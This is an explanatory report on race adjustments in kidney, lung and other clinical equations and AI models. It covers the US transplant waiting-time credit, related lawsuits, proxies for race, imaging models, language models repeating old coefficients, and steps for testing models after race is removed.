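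Timing is another problem, because the model estimates a jump in January 2023 but programmes submitted their applications gradually. By 5 July 2023 the OPTN had completed 6,103 modifications, less than a third of the eventual total, and 506 of the candidates with modifications had received a kidney. Only 12 of 232 programmes had confirmed that their review was finished. The policy should have produced a gradual change through 2023 more than a sudden one, so 5.3 is best read as an approximate average.

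A second analysis, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024), supports the main result. It followed 166,099 adults over the 14 months before and after the policy. It used Cox models, which compare how quickly an event happens in different groups, and adjusted for age, diagnosis, insurance, previous time on dialysis and other characteristics. Deceased-donor transplants became more frequent for Black candidates after January 2023, but not for similar candidates of other races. Both studies use the same national records, so the second confirms that the result does not depend on one statistical method but cannot rule out the effect of the earlier ban.

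Neither study shows that the policy saved lives. Lyden and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list were falling for everyone, with no apparent difference between Black and other candidates. The follow-up was also short compared with a typical wait. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the candidates who received credit had a transplant by June 2025. Some of them would have reached the top of the list by then anyway, and nearly two-thirds of the candidates who received credit had not had a transplant.

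### Whether other candidates lost kidneys

Moving one person up a waiting list moves others down. The data don't firmly establish whether the policy harmed people of other races, although L. Ebony Boulware, who co-wrote the review of race in kidney equations with Mohottige, argued in a commentary that the findings suggest it did not.

The study included about 2.2 other candidates for each Black candidate. If every additional kidney for a Black candidate had otherwise gone to someone else in the study, the transplant rate for other candidates would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The confidence interval excludes a fall that large but includes falls of up to 1.8, three-quarters of the maximum. The best estimate is a fall of 0.6, which would mean that about a quarter of the additional kidneys for Black candidates would otherwise have gone to other candidates.

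Any such loss would have been easy to overlook because the number of transplants was growing. The national total rose from 24,435 in the year before July 2022 to 26,835 in the year after. Transplants increased by 14 percent for Black patients and by 8 percent for everyone else. So other candidates could have received more kidneys than before, but fewer than they would have without the policy. Defenders of the policy can reply that these candidates would lose only the places in the queue that the old equation had given them.

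### Who received no credit

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit, which surprised Khazanchi. In a separate national study, Schold found that programmes had obtained credit for 32 percent of Black candidates' listings. Candidates with credit were mostly older and female and had a higher body-mass index.

Not all of the other 68 percent were missed. Some never had an eGFR in the narrow range where the coefficient made a difference, and others first learned of their kidney disease when they needed emergency dialysis. But the share varied between transplant centres. Schold told Glasgow that some centres may have been better at finding old results, or may have had more patients who qualified.

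The records of Northwestern Medicine in Chicago show where the process broke down. UNOS gave the centre a list of 274 Black candidates to review. Obayemi and colleagues found that:

- 109 gained waiting time
- 104 had no qualifying laboratory result in the records that staff could see
- 26 had already received a transplant
- 26 had come off the list for another reason
- 9 had died

The paper describes all 274 as eligible, but UNOS had selected them by race. Nobody knows how many of the 104 had an affected test elsewhere. If all of them did, the centre missed about half of the candidates whom credit could still have helped. Patients without credit were more likely to have only blood tests from their time on dialysis, which are usually too late to prove an earlier start.

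Northwestern's staff searched the centre's own electronic records by hand, but a patient's earlier tests may be with a family doctor, an emergency department or a commercial laboratory. Obayemi and colleagues suggest employing staff to help patients request old results and giving patients a script for calling clinics. They cite two other single-centre studies in which 26 and 54.3 percent of candidates gained time.

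The paper reports the size of the credits inconsistently. Its abstract gives a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7, while the results section swaps them. The abstract is right, because the 109 patients gained 298.45 years in total, an average of 2.74 each. The median was therefore below the 1.9-year delay predicted by modelling, not above it as the paper claims. By mid-July 2024, 27 of the 109 had received a kidney.

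The need for old records also favours people who had better medical care, because someone who saw a kidney specialist for years probably has a test that proves the delay. People who rarely saw a doctor may have nothing to submit. Schold raises this concern about access to care in general. At Northwestern, however, patients with and without credit did not differ significantly in insurance, education or neighbourhood deprivation.

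### Objections to the credit

Only candidates registered as Black or African American can receive the credit, so a policy meant to undo the past use of race itself uses race. The political climate has become less favourable to such policies. The conservative magazine The Federalist (2026) quotes a federal rule on transplant hospitals, effective July 2026, under which allocation "should not be made on the basis of race". The rule does not address the eGFR credit and refers to the OPTN's framework as the proper source of criteria.

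HRSA answers that nobody used the race-based calculation for other candidates. A candidate registered with several races can qualify if one of them is Black. Race is also hard to replace as a criterion because many old laboratory reports printed both results for every patient, so a White patient's report could show the same 22 and 19 as a Black patient's. Only the patient's recorded race indicates which number the doctor used.

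A narrower objection, which is harder to answer, is that the policy attributes a Black patient's entire delay in joining the list to the old equation, although doctors also refer many White patients late. Suppose two men had a race-free eGFR of 19 in December 2020, but neither joined the list until December 2022, before starting dialysis. The White man's waiting time begins in 2022, while the Black man's is backdated to 2020 because his race-adjusted result was 22.

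Some committee members made a similar point about candidates already on dialysis and wanted to exclude them. Others replied that an inflated eGFR could have caused the late referral. The committees let dialysis patients qualify for the correction, but required proof of a test on which the race coefficient had changed their eligibility for the list. This proves that the equation affected the result, but not that the patient would otherwise have joined the list that day. An exact correction would require knowing when each doctor would have made the referral, and old records do not contain that information.

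The credit also helps only people who get onto a transplant list, not those who died before listing or became too ill for surgery while a high eGFR delayed their referral. Jazmin Evans, a patient interviewed by The Markup, said that some people "will probably never know this happened to them". Extra waiting time cannot replace earlier treatment that might have kept someone's kidneys working. Khazanchi's team acknowledges that the policy is narrow and that patients who face other barriers to kidney care need separate help.

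Checking whether such help works will require data on race even after the equations stop using it. Lapid reports for Reuters that the researchers warn that efforts to stop collecting race and ethnicity data in the US Renal Data System, the national register of kidney failure, could undermine monitoring of transplant inequities.

### The lawsuits

Several Black patients have sued UNOS and their hospitals for damages over the old equation. Much of the argument concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal financial assistance.

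In Tennessee, Dexter Welch sued UNOS and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in April 2024. Vanderbilt had found a 2011 test that qualified him for credit, and UNOS added 2,417 days, more than six and a half years, to his waiting time in late 2023. By then he had been inactive on the list for about a year. In February 2025, the court rejected his Title VI claim against UNOS because its federal contract pays for services and is not financial assistance. The court let a state-law discrimination claim against UNOS and discrimination claims against Vanderbilt continue (Midpage, *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing*, 2025). The defendants argue that the equation was standard medical practice and that they did not intend to discriminate.

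A federal judge in Georgia reached a different result on Title VI in February 2026. Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al* reports that the judge refused to dismiss a Black veteran's claim against UNOS. The Georgia case was at an earlier stage, so UNOS may still win on the same point.

The case that could affect the most people is in Los Angeles, where Anthony Randall sued UNOS and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center on behalf of himself and other Black patients. In March 2024 the court allowed his discrimination claims to proceed, according to Midpage's *Anthony Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2024). The court dismissed his request for an order against the defendants because he had since received a kidney. This court and the one in Tennessee both rejected the argument that the patients had sued too late. Randall and Welch said they learned of the equation's effect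 in 2023, when programmes had to notify candidates.

Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles judge heard the request to make the case a class action in February 2026 but did not rule immediately. If she certifies the class, the case could cover thousands of patients nationwide, including some who never received credit.

UNOS has also asked to be removed from a proposed class action, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated kidney function, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. The old rule did set a threshold of 20 without naming an equation. But the plaintiffs can reply that the OPTN's 2022 ban shows the network could restrict the choice of equation. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether UNOS or any hospital is liable.

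## What removing race does inside a clinical AI model

Transplant programmes could undo the kidney equation's race adjustment because it was one number in a published formula. Dividing an old eGFR by 1.159 removes it. A clinical AI model rarely contains such a number. Developers train it on the records of past patients, and it may combine hundreds of variables. They can delete the race field and retrain the model, but other variables will still carry information about race.

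In the United States, a patient's postcode, insurance, preferred language, hospital and even X-ray images can be proxies for race. The effect of removing race from a model depends on how strongly these proxies predict race and on what is wrong with the training data.

### The average that a race-blind model predicts

A model that doesn't receive race must give the same prediction to any two patients whose other inputs match. If it fits the training data well, it predicts the average of the groups' risks, weighted by each group's share of the patients with those inputs:

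predicted risk = (share in group A × risk in group A) + (share in group B × risk in group B)

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with the same inputs, 200 are in group A and have a 12 percent risk, and 800 are in group B and have an 8 percent risk. That gives 24 expected cases in group A and 64 in group B, or 88 in total, so the model predicts 8.8 percent for everyone.

If doctors offer a scan to patients with a predicted risk of 10 percent or more, a model that uses race selects everyone in group A, while the race-blind model selects nobody. The race-blind model's average prediction of 8.8 percent is still correct, because 88 of the 1,000 patients develop the disease.

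A proxy for race changes the mix of groups that a prediction averages over. Suppose the model also receives the patient's postcode, which has no effect on risk within either group. In a neighbourhood where 90 percent of similar patients belong to group A, the prediction rises to 11.6 percent and everyone gets a scan, including group B patients whose risk is only 8 percent. Where group A makes up 10 percent, the prediction is 8.4 percent and group A patients there get no scan. With the postcode, the model recovers most of the effect of race for patients who live mostly among their own group, but it misclassifies those who don't.

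Patients may not prefer this to the open use of race. Adibi and Sadatsafavi surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries and found that about 75 percent were comfortable with a clinical calculator using race or ethnicity, compared with 47 percent for a postcode (*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, 2026).

The refitted kidney equation is also an average, so its results fall between the two old ones. For lungs, Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that GLI Global's expected FEV1 for Black adults in an American health survey was about 62 percent of the way from the old Black value to the old White value. For Asian adults, it was 39 percent of the way.

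They interpret these figures as hidden assumptions about what causes the gap in lung function between Black and White adults. On this reading, using GLI Global amounts to assuming that harmful social and environmental conditions caused 62 percent of the gap, whereas an earlier study led by Adibi attributed 26 percent to such conditions. The 26 percent estimate may be too low, because surveys measure only some of the conditions that damage lungs. But using an average still implies some view of the cause, even if nobody chose the average for that reason.

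GLI Global uses deliberately chosen weights, but in most AI models the weights depend on who is in the training data. If group A made up half of similar patients in the example, the race-blind prediction would be 10 percent and everyone would get a scan.

### The same effect in breast cancer screening

In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed race from a model that helps doctors decide how often to screen a woman and whether to add other scans. They used records from 931,186 women aged 40 to 74. The table shows yearly rates of advanced cancer among women screened every year.

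| Group | Observed rate | Predicted without race | Predicted divided by observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.030% | 0.039% | 1.28 |
| Black | 0.083% | 0.051% | 0.61 |
| Hispanic | 0.041% | 0.040% | 0.97 |
| White | 0.040% | 0.044% | 1.08 |

White women had about 71 percent of these screening examinations and Black women 9 percent, so the average rate is close to White women's. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, removing race lowered the share the model placed in its intermediate or high risk categories from 75.3 to 47.5 percent. Among Asian women who developed it, the share rose from 6.1 to 16.7 percent.

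Including race also has a drawback. The original model put 58.5 percent of all Black women in those two categories, compared with 24.1 percent for the version without race. Most of these women will never have advanced breast cancer, and extra tests can lead to false alarms and unnecessary biopsies.

Removing race hardly affected how well the model ranked women by risk. The area under the curve (AUC), also called the C statistic, fell from 0.682 to 0.677 overall and rose slightly among Black women. A developer who checked only the AUC would conclude that race made almost no difference.

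With race included, predictions matched the observed rate exactly in every group. The match is probably partly automatic, because a model with a term for each group reproduces each group's average in the data used to fit it. The model without race greatly underestimated the rate for Black women, which is harder to dismiss. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) reports a milder example outside medicine, in which a model without race or gender slightly overestimated women's credit risk.

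### When race corrects for poor records

Including race can improve a model's predictions when another input is less reliable for one group. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied ten-year colorectal cancer risk in 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States, 69 percent of them Black. Black participants had a slightly higher rate of colorectal cancer than White participants, but a smaller share reported a family history of the disease (5.9 against 8.4 percent) and a larger share did not know their family history.

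A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74 percent among White participants but made no difference among Black participants, probably because many Black participants with no recorded family history actually had one. A race-blind model treats a missing family history as equally strong evidence of lower risk for everyone.

Zink and colleagues compared a race-blind model with one that included race and weighted family history differently for Black participants. The race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. Black participants made up 66.1 percent of the half with the highest predicted risk under the race-blind model, compared with 74.4 percent under the model that included race. In this case, removing race could mean that fewer Black patients are offered screening.

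Other research supports the premise. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, a 2022 study of 522,105 primary care patients, found that the completeness of family history records differed by race, ethnicity and language. In *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* (2024), a statistical procedure kept family history as a predictor for European Americans but dropped it for African Americans, although such procedures can also drop a useful predictor when a group is small.

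Poor records may not fully explain the result. Black participants without a reported family history had 38 percent higher odds of cancer than similar White participants. This difference could also reflect less screening or worse access to care. The 2025 breast cancer study found a similar underestimate for Black patients, but it did not isolate the effect of poor records.

### When race preserves past undertreatment

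The case for including race in a model depends on an accurate record of the outcome. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) presents an argument by Manski and others that prediction needs only a statistical association, so it doesn't matter that race is a social category or that nobody has shown a causal link to the disease. The argument is sound for predicting what will be recorded, but records can reflect who received care instead of who was ill.

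Suppose 10 percent of patients in each of two racial groups have a disease, but doctors diagnose only 60 percent of the cases in group A and 90 percent in group B. The recorded rates are then 6 percent for group A and 9 percent for group B. A model trained on these records with race as an input predicts 6 percent for group A. If doctors therefore test those patients less, they will miss more cases, and the next model will be trained on records with the same gap.

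If group A again makes up a fifth of the patients, a race-blind model predicts 8.4 percent for everyone, which is closer to group A's true rate. Yet the model that uses race would look more accurate when checked against the records, because its predictions match the recorded rates exactly. The model that used race also did better on this check in the colorectal cancer study, but the outcome there was more trustworthy. Zink and colleagues used cancer registries and death records as well as surveys, and their result held under other definitions of the outcome.

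Removing race from a model does not fully correct bias in the outcome it is trained to predict. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) describes an algorithm that selected patients for extra services and used health care use as a measure of illness. Some Black patients appeared ineligible despite being in worse health. A model without a race field would still learn to predict health care use, and other variables correlated with race could still lower its predictions for Black patients.

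### When the measures disagree

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) compared models with and without race in 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer. The models predicted the risk that the cancer would return within three years, and a risk of 5 percent or more counted as a reason for closer follow-up. Each cell gives the result without race, then with it.

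| Group | Recurrences missed | False alarms among patients without recurrence | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7% → 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5% → 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2% → 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7% → 67.5% |

Net benefit combines missed recurrences and false alarms into one score, expressed here as a share of the best possible score. At a 5 percent threshold, one missed recurrence counts as much as 19 false alarms. For Black patients, including race prevented a few missed recurrences but added enough false alarms to lower the net benefit.

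Khor and colleagues conclude that omitting race can worsen predictions for minority patients. Their calibration results support this, since the race-blind model underestimated risk for high-risk Black patients and adding race largely corrected the error. The net benefit results are less favourable to including race, although the differences are small. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have given a net benefit of 67.5 percent, higher than either model.

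When the researchers fitted a separate model for each racial group, the AUC fell in every group, probably because the smaller groups had too few patients.

Khor and colleagues may also have missed some recurrences in patients who had fewer follow-up tests, because they identified recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of care. A large distortion is less likely, though, because they had validated this method in their own data and all the patients belonged to one health system.

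### Race in medical images

A model can infer a patient's race from an X-ray even when race is not an input. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally cannot do. The models' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

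The researchers could not find a simple explanation. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body size reached only 0.65. The models usually did almost as well with one-ninth of an image as with all of it, and they still worked on images filtered until no anatomy was visible. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites later research that found that technical settings, such as the angle of the X-ray, were a major clue.

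A model that can infer race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) varied how strongly models for detecting an enlarged heart encoded race. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to have larger differences in error rates between Black and White patients, and some of the fairer models were just as accurate overall.

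*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar relationship across a much larger set of X-ray models. Training methods that suppress demographic information narrowed the differences in error rates between patient groups at the original hospital, with little loss in AUC. But the gains did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic, models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere.

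Narrowing the differences in error rates also made calibration less equal between groups. This conflict is partly mathematical, because when two groups have different rates of disease, a model generally cannot be well calibrated in both and also have equal error rates.

More recent work suggests that much of the racial difference arises at the decision threshold. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from two American hospitals. Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC. But with one threshold for all patients, false alarm rates differed significantly by race for 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other.

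At the first hospital, the median difference between the groups with the most and fewest false alarms was 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the second, it was 6. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases. As in the breast cancer model, patients were ranked in roughly the right order within each group, but a single cut-off had different effects across groups.

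Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern when the part of the model that processes images had random, untrained settings. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come mainly from what that part learns in training. At the first hospital, the test could detect only AUC differences of about 0.08 or more, so smaller differences in ranking could still exist.

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* also cites research in which single-disease models encoded race about as strongly as a model trained on ordinary photographs. This suggests that the single-disease models relied on race very little, if at all. Racial differences were larger in a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks.

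Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested foundation models by mathematically erasing sex, race and age information from their image data. This narrowed the differences between age groups in how often the models classified sick patients as healthy. The erasure removed only information that a simple linear method could recover, so a more complex model might still infer a patient's race.

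### When stored results change their meaning

Changing an equation also affects AI models that never receive the patient's race, because many of their inputs, such as eGFR and percent predicted, are already calculated when hospitals store them. After a laboratory switches to CKD-EPI 2021, an unchanged model that predicts kidney failure from eGFR will give Black patients a higher risk and most other patients a lower one, even though their kidney function is the same.

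The new eGFR can also carry different information about race. In the Amsterdam study, Huisman and colleagues found that, under the old race-based equation, participants of African origin had an average eGFR 3 to 5 points higher than others of the same age and sex. Without the race adjustment, their average was about 9 to 10 points lower than the others'.

Removing race from the lung function equation made its z-scores a better proxy for race. Z-scores from GLI-2012 did not correlate with race because each group had its own standard, but Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out that z-scores from GLI Global do.

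Old results can also serve as training labels, the answers that a model learns to reproduce. Suppose a developer trains a model to detect kidney disease from images, with disease defined as an eGFR below 60. Under CKD-EPI 2009, a Black patient and a White patient with the same creatinine could have different labels. If the model can infer race from the image, it can learn the old race coefficient even if no one programs it in.

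Old labels can make a working model appear to fail after the switch to race-neutral equations. In University of Pennsylvania data, a model that perfectly reproduced the old labels for restriction would identify at most 71 percent of the Black patients who have restriction under GLI Global.

There is little direct evidence of how much removing race from an equation changes a clinical AI model's predictions. Li and Padman (2025), in *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction*, predicted kidney failure in 1,422 patients using eGFR calculated with and without race. Wrong predictions fell from 33 to 28 when race was removed, but only 7 patients were predicted wrongly in both cases, so the choice of equation had a large effect on which patients the model got wrong.

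Li and Padman write in the study's abstract that the new equation reduced racial bias, but they base this on errors among African American patients falling from 4 to 1. They acknowledge that the numbers are too small for firm conclusions. The errors they list by race also add up to 16 and 17, not 33 and 28.

The same eGFR from the new equation may still reflect different kidney function in different groups. *Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease* compared CKD-EPI 2021 with measured GFR in a British study. The equation underestimated GFR by 7.6 points in Black patients and overestimated it by 7.5 points in South Asian patients. If these errors also occur elsewhere, a model that receives race could learn to correct them, as it did for family history.

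Developers can avoid the change in meaning by using the original measurements, such as creatinine or FEV1 in litres. These may also contain useful information that an equation removes. Adibi and Sadatsafavi compared ways of predicting death within ten years among Americans with lung disease, symptoms or a history of smoking. A score that used the same expected FEV1 for everyone had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for GLI Global and 0.604 for GLI-2012.

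Much of that advantage probably comes from age, since older people have a lower FEV1 and a higher risk of death. Such a score could predict death well but would be useless for diagnosis, because it would label many healthy older people as ill.

### Language models that repeated the old adjustments

Language models can reproduce race adjustments from their training text. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each, between May and August 2023. When asked how to calculate eGFR, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race, and some answers justified this with false claims about Black people's muscle mass.

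Every model gave some race-based answers when asked about the lung capacity of a Black man or woman, but none did when the question left out race. Answers also varied between runs, so a single test could miss the problem.

In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much three language models adjust kidney function estimates for race. They asked the models to estimate GFR for 20,000 imaginary patients of different ages, sexes, creatinine levels and races, then fitted a formula with the same structure as CKD-EPI 2009 to the answers. The formula's race term shows how much each model raised its estimate for a Black patient compared with a White patient who was otherwise the same.

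| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| CKD-EPI 2009 | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4 almost exactly reproduced the old race coefficient, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a larger adjustment, and Gemini 1.5 Pro made almost none. Han and colleagues also found racial adjustments in the models' estimates of lung function.

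The study appeared in April 2026 but tested models from 2023 and 2024, which newer ones have since overtaken. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated these tests on the latest models, so it is unclear whether current models still adjust for race.

The older models also made errors unrelated to race. For the same imaginary patients, GPT-4's estimates averaged 111.7, compared with 92.7 from CKD-EPI 2021. A system that sends the patient's values to a calculator with the current formula would avoid both problems.

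## Deciding whether to remove race from a clinical AI model and testing the result

A hospital that finds race among the inputs of an AI model cannot settle the matter by deleting the field, because the retrained model will average over groups and may recover race from proxies. The hospital has to find out what removal would do to its own patients. The kidney and lung changes suggest seven steps:

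1. Write down what race stands for in the model. The investigators behind the 1999 kidney equation attributed its coefficient to muscle mass without measuring muscle. Race may stand for a body measurement, living conditions, incomplete records or unequal treatment, and each has a different remedy.
2. Compare four options on the same patients: deleting the race term, refitting the model without it, measuring the cause directly, and keeping race while disclosing its use. In the kidney validation data, refitting halved the error that deleting the coefficient caused for Black participants, and adding cystatin C removed nearly all of it.
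3. Count who crosses each threshold that uses the score. The new lung equation made fewer Black veterans eligible for lung cancer surgery but more of them eligible for lung volume reduction.
4. Run the new version silently, which means calculating its scores for current patients without showing them to anyone. In Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024), the researchers behind the Stanford kidney study note that many health systems installed CKD-EPI 2021 without thoroughly evaluating its effect on care.
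5. Tell users whose scores will rise and whose will fall. The National Kidney Foundation's model notice to clinicians left out the direction of the change.
6. Track what clinicians do and what happens to patients, as well as the scores. At Stanford, many Black patients' results moved to a more severe stage, but referrals did not detectably change.
7. Find the people whom the old version harmed and correct those decisions where possible. Hospitals had to search their own files for transplant candidates because the OPTN had never stored the higher eGFRs that delayed them.

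### Three positions on race in prediction models

People disagree mostly about which of the four options to choose. Those who would remove race from every model argue that it is a social category, recorded inconsistently, and that a patient should not get different care because of a label. They also argue that a general rule against race would not require anyone to prove harm one tool at a time. The California Health Care Foundation (CHCF) notes that harmful tools persist because clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers share responsibility for them, and that AI could spread the tools' biases further.

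In response to the claim that doctors need race to tailor care, the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) says they should instead use the most relevant, evidence-based factors. This is a good answer when such factors are available, but without them, a race-blind model gives each patient the average for an even broader group than a race-based model does.

The argument for keeping race in a model is that leaving it out may cause the model to underestimate some patients' risk, and those patients may then miss a scan or referral that the model was meant to prompt. Coots, Goel, Kent and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk*. Leaving out race made predictions substantially less accurate for some groups. Yet at least 95 percent of people would have received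 the same decision either way, and most of the others were so close to the threshold that the change in decision made little difference to their expected benefit. The gain from using race could be larger when care is rationed.

Opponents of using race can reply that removing it usually does little harm, but the comparison behind this claim assumed that the race-based predictions were correct. It therefore does not show what happens when the records reflect unequal care.

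La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025) argue in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* that some differences in outcomes persist after accounting for every known risk factor. In those cases, they write, reducing unequal harm may require using race explicitly, for example by setting a different threshold for each group.

A third position is to replace race with a better measurement. If a model includes whatever causes the difference between groups, race adds nothing to the prediction. Cystatin C came close to making race unnecessary in kidney equations, but sitting height did not explain the difference in lung function. This approach depends on finding the right measurement and on every group having equal access to the test.

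The three positions lead to different choices mainly when no better measurement exists and removing race makes decisions worse for the group affected. In that situation, the case for keeping race is strongest if the outcome data are trustworthy, the same group benefits and patients are told that race is used. If the outcome data record who received care, more accurate predictions may only reproduce undertreatment.

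### PREVENT, a heart-risk equation where race raised the score

Removing race can also make Black patients look healthier. According to *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, by the health policy organisation KFF, the older American heart-risk calculator gave Black patients a higher ten-year risk than other patients with the same other risk factors. KFF warns that this may have led to disproportionate prescribing of statins, which lower cholesterol.

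In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations, which do not use race. They add kidney function as a predictor and can include an index of neighbourhood deprivation. The index is meant to measure social conditions directly, but because it depends on where a patient lives, it can also act as a proxy for race.

James Diao and his colleagues estimated in 2024 that switching to PREVENT would reduce the number of American adults taking or eligible for statins by 14.3 million. The switch would affect a larger share of Black adults than White adults. This isn't necessarily harmful, because the older equations often overestimated risk. But the kidney change was expected to have the opposite effect, bringing Black patients more treatment.

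PREVENT also uses newer data and different predictors, so comparing it with the old equations does not isolate the effect of removing race. A hospital that updates an AI model should test at least three versions: the old model, the old model refitted without race, and the new model. Otherwise, it could attribute a change to the removal of race when the change came from newer data.

### An invented referral model

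In this invented example, several clinics use a model to predict which of their 10,000 patients will develop serious kidney disease within two years. The model recommends a specialist referral when the predicted risk is 10 percent or more. Group A has 2,000 patients and group B has 8,000. Patients fall into four profiles based on the model's inputs other than group.

| Profile | Group A: patients and risk | Group B: patients and risk | Prediction after refitting without race |
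|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 at 3% | 5,000 at 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Lower borderline | 400 at 12% | 1,600 at 8% | 8.8% |
| Upper borderline | 300 at 14% | 700 at 9% | 10.5% |
| High | 300 at 30% | 700 at 20% | 23.0% |

In this simplified example, the records are accurate, the race-based model predicts every risk exactly, and no other input is a proxy for race. Over two years, 210 people in group A and 421 in group B develop the disease. The next table compares the options. "Race deleted" means applying group B's formula to everyone, as American hospitals did when they dropped the kidney coefficient. A missed case is someone who develops the disease but was not recommended for referral.

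| Version | Predicted cases divided by actual cases (A, B) | Referrals recommended (A, B) | Missed cases (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With race | 1.00, 1.00 | 1,000, 700 | 30, 281 |
| Race deleted | 0.65, 1.00 | 300, 700 | 120, 281 |
| Refitted without race | 0.74, 1.13 | 600, 1,400 | 78, 218 |
| Refitted, with an 8% threshold | 0.74, 1.13 | 1,000, 3,000 | 30, 90 |

Refitting the model reduces total missed cases from 311 to 296, with 300 more referrals, but missed cases in group A rise from 30 to 78. The model now predicts only about three-quarters of that group's cases. Clinics that look only at the totals would not see these problems in group A.

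Removing race makes the model look fairer by another common measure, the share of cases it misses in each group. With race, the model misses 14 percent of the cases in group A and 67 percent of those in group B. After refitting without race, it misses 37 and 52 percent, which is much closer to equal. Because a model generally cannot satisfy both measures when the groups' disease rates differ, La Cava and colleagues advise developers to decide first which error does more harm. The clinics should make that choice before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever measure looks better.

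Lowering the threshold to 8 percent restores every lost referral in group A without using race. It also raises total referrals from 1,700 to 4,000, which may be more than the kidney specialists can handle.

A better measurement could catch more cases than race does. Suppose a urine test is positive for 40 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B among the 2,000 patients in the lower borderline profile. In both groups, the risk is 24 percent after a positive test and 4 percent after a negative one. These figures reproduce the original risks of 12 and 8 percent, so the test explains the whole difference between the groups. Referring the 480 patients who test positive would catch about 115 of the profile's 176 cases. With the race-based model, the clinics would refer only the 400 patients in group A and catch 48 cases. Real tests rarely explain a difference so completely, and the clinics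 would have to pay to test all 2,000 patients.

Refitting the model without race and keeping the original threshold changes the recommendation for 1,100 patients. Of these, 400 in group A lose a referral and 700 in group B gain one. Their care changes only if clinicians follow the score. If clinicians follow the new recommendation for a quarter of these patients, chosen without regard to who will become ill, care changes for 275 people. Group A then has 12 additional missed cases, compared with 48 if clinicians follow every new recommendation.

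### Testing the new version before and after it goes live

A silent run shows within weeks how many recommendations would change. Measuring calibration and missed cases takes longer, because the clinics in the example must wait two years to learn who develops the disease. They can get an earlier answer by applying both versions of the model to older records with known outcomes.

Some missed cases will not appear in the records, because patients who are not referred have fewer tests and their disease may go undiagnosed. If half of group A's 78 missed cases are never diagnosed, the audit will find only 39. The clinics can check for this by testing a random sample of patients below the threshold in each group.

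The audit also needs enough patients. In the example, the refitted model predicts 156 cases in group A and 210 occur, a gap too large to attribute to chance. In a clinic with a tenth as many patients, the model would predict about 16 cases and 21 would occur, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Splitting the groups further makes this problem worse. La Cava and colleagues divided 198,823 emergency department admissions at a Boston hospital by race, sex, age and language. Only about 65 percent of the resulting subgroups were large enough to reliably detect a difference between outcome rates of 20 and 50 percent. About 20 percent were large enough to detect a difference between rates of 40 and 50 percent. Small hospitals may need to pool their results.

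A silent run cannot show how clinicians will respond to the new score, because they do not see it. The hospital can measure their response by introducing the new version in a few clinics at a time, in random order, and comparing them with clinics still using the old one. The Stanford study had no such comparison group. Each displayed score should carry a version label so that clinicians do not mistake a change in the model for a change in the patient.

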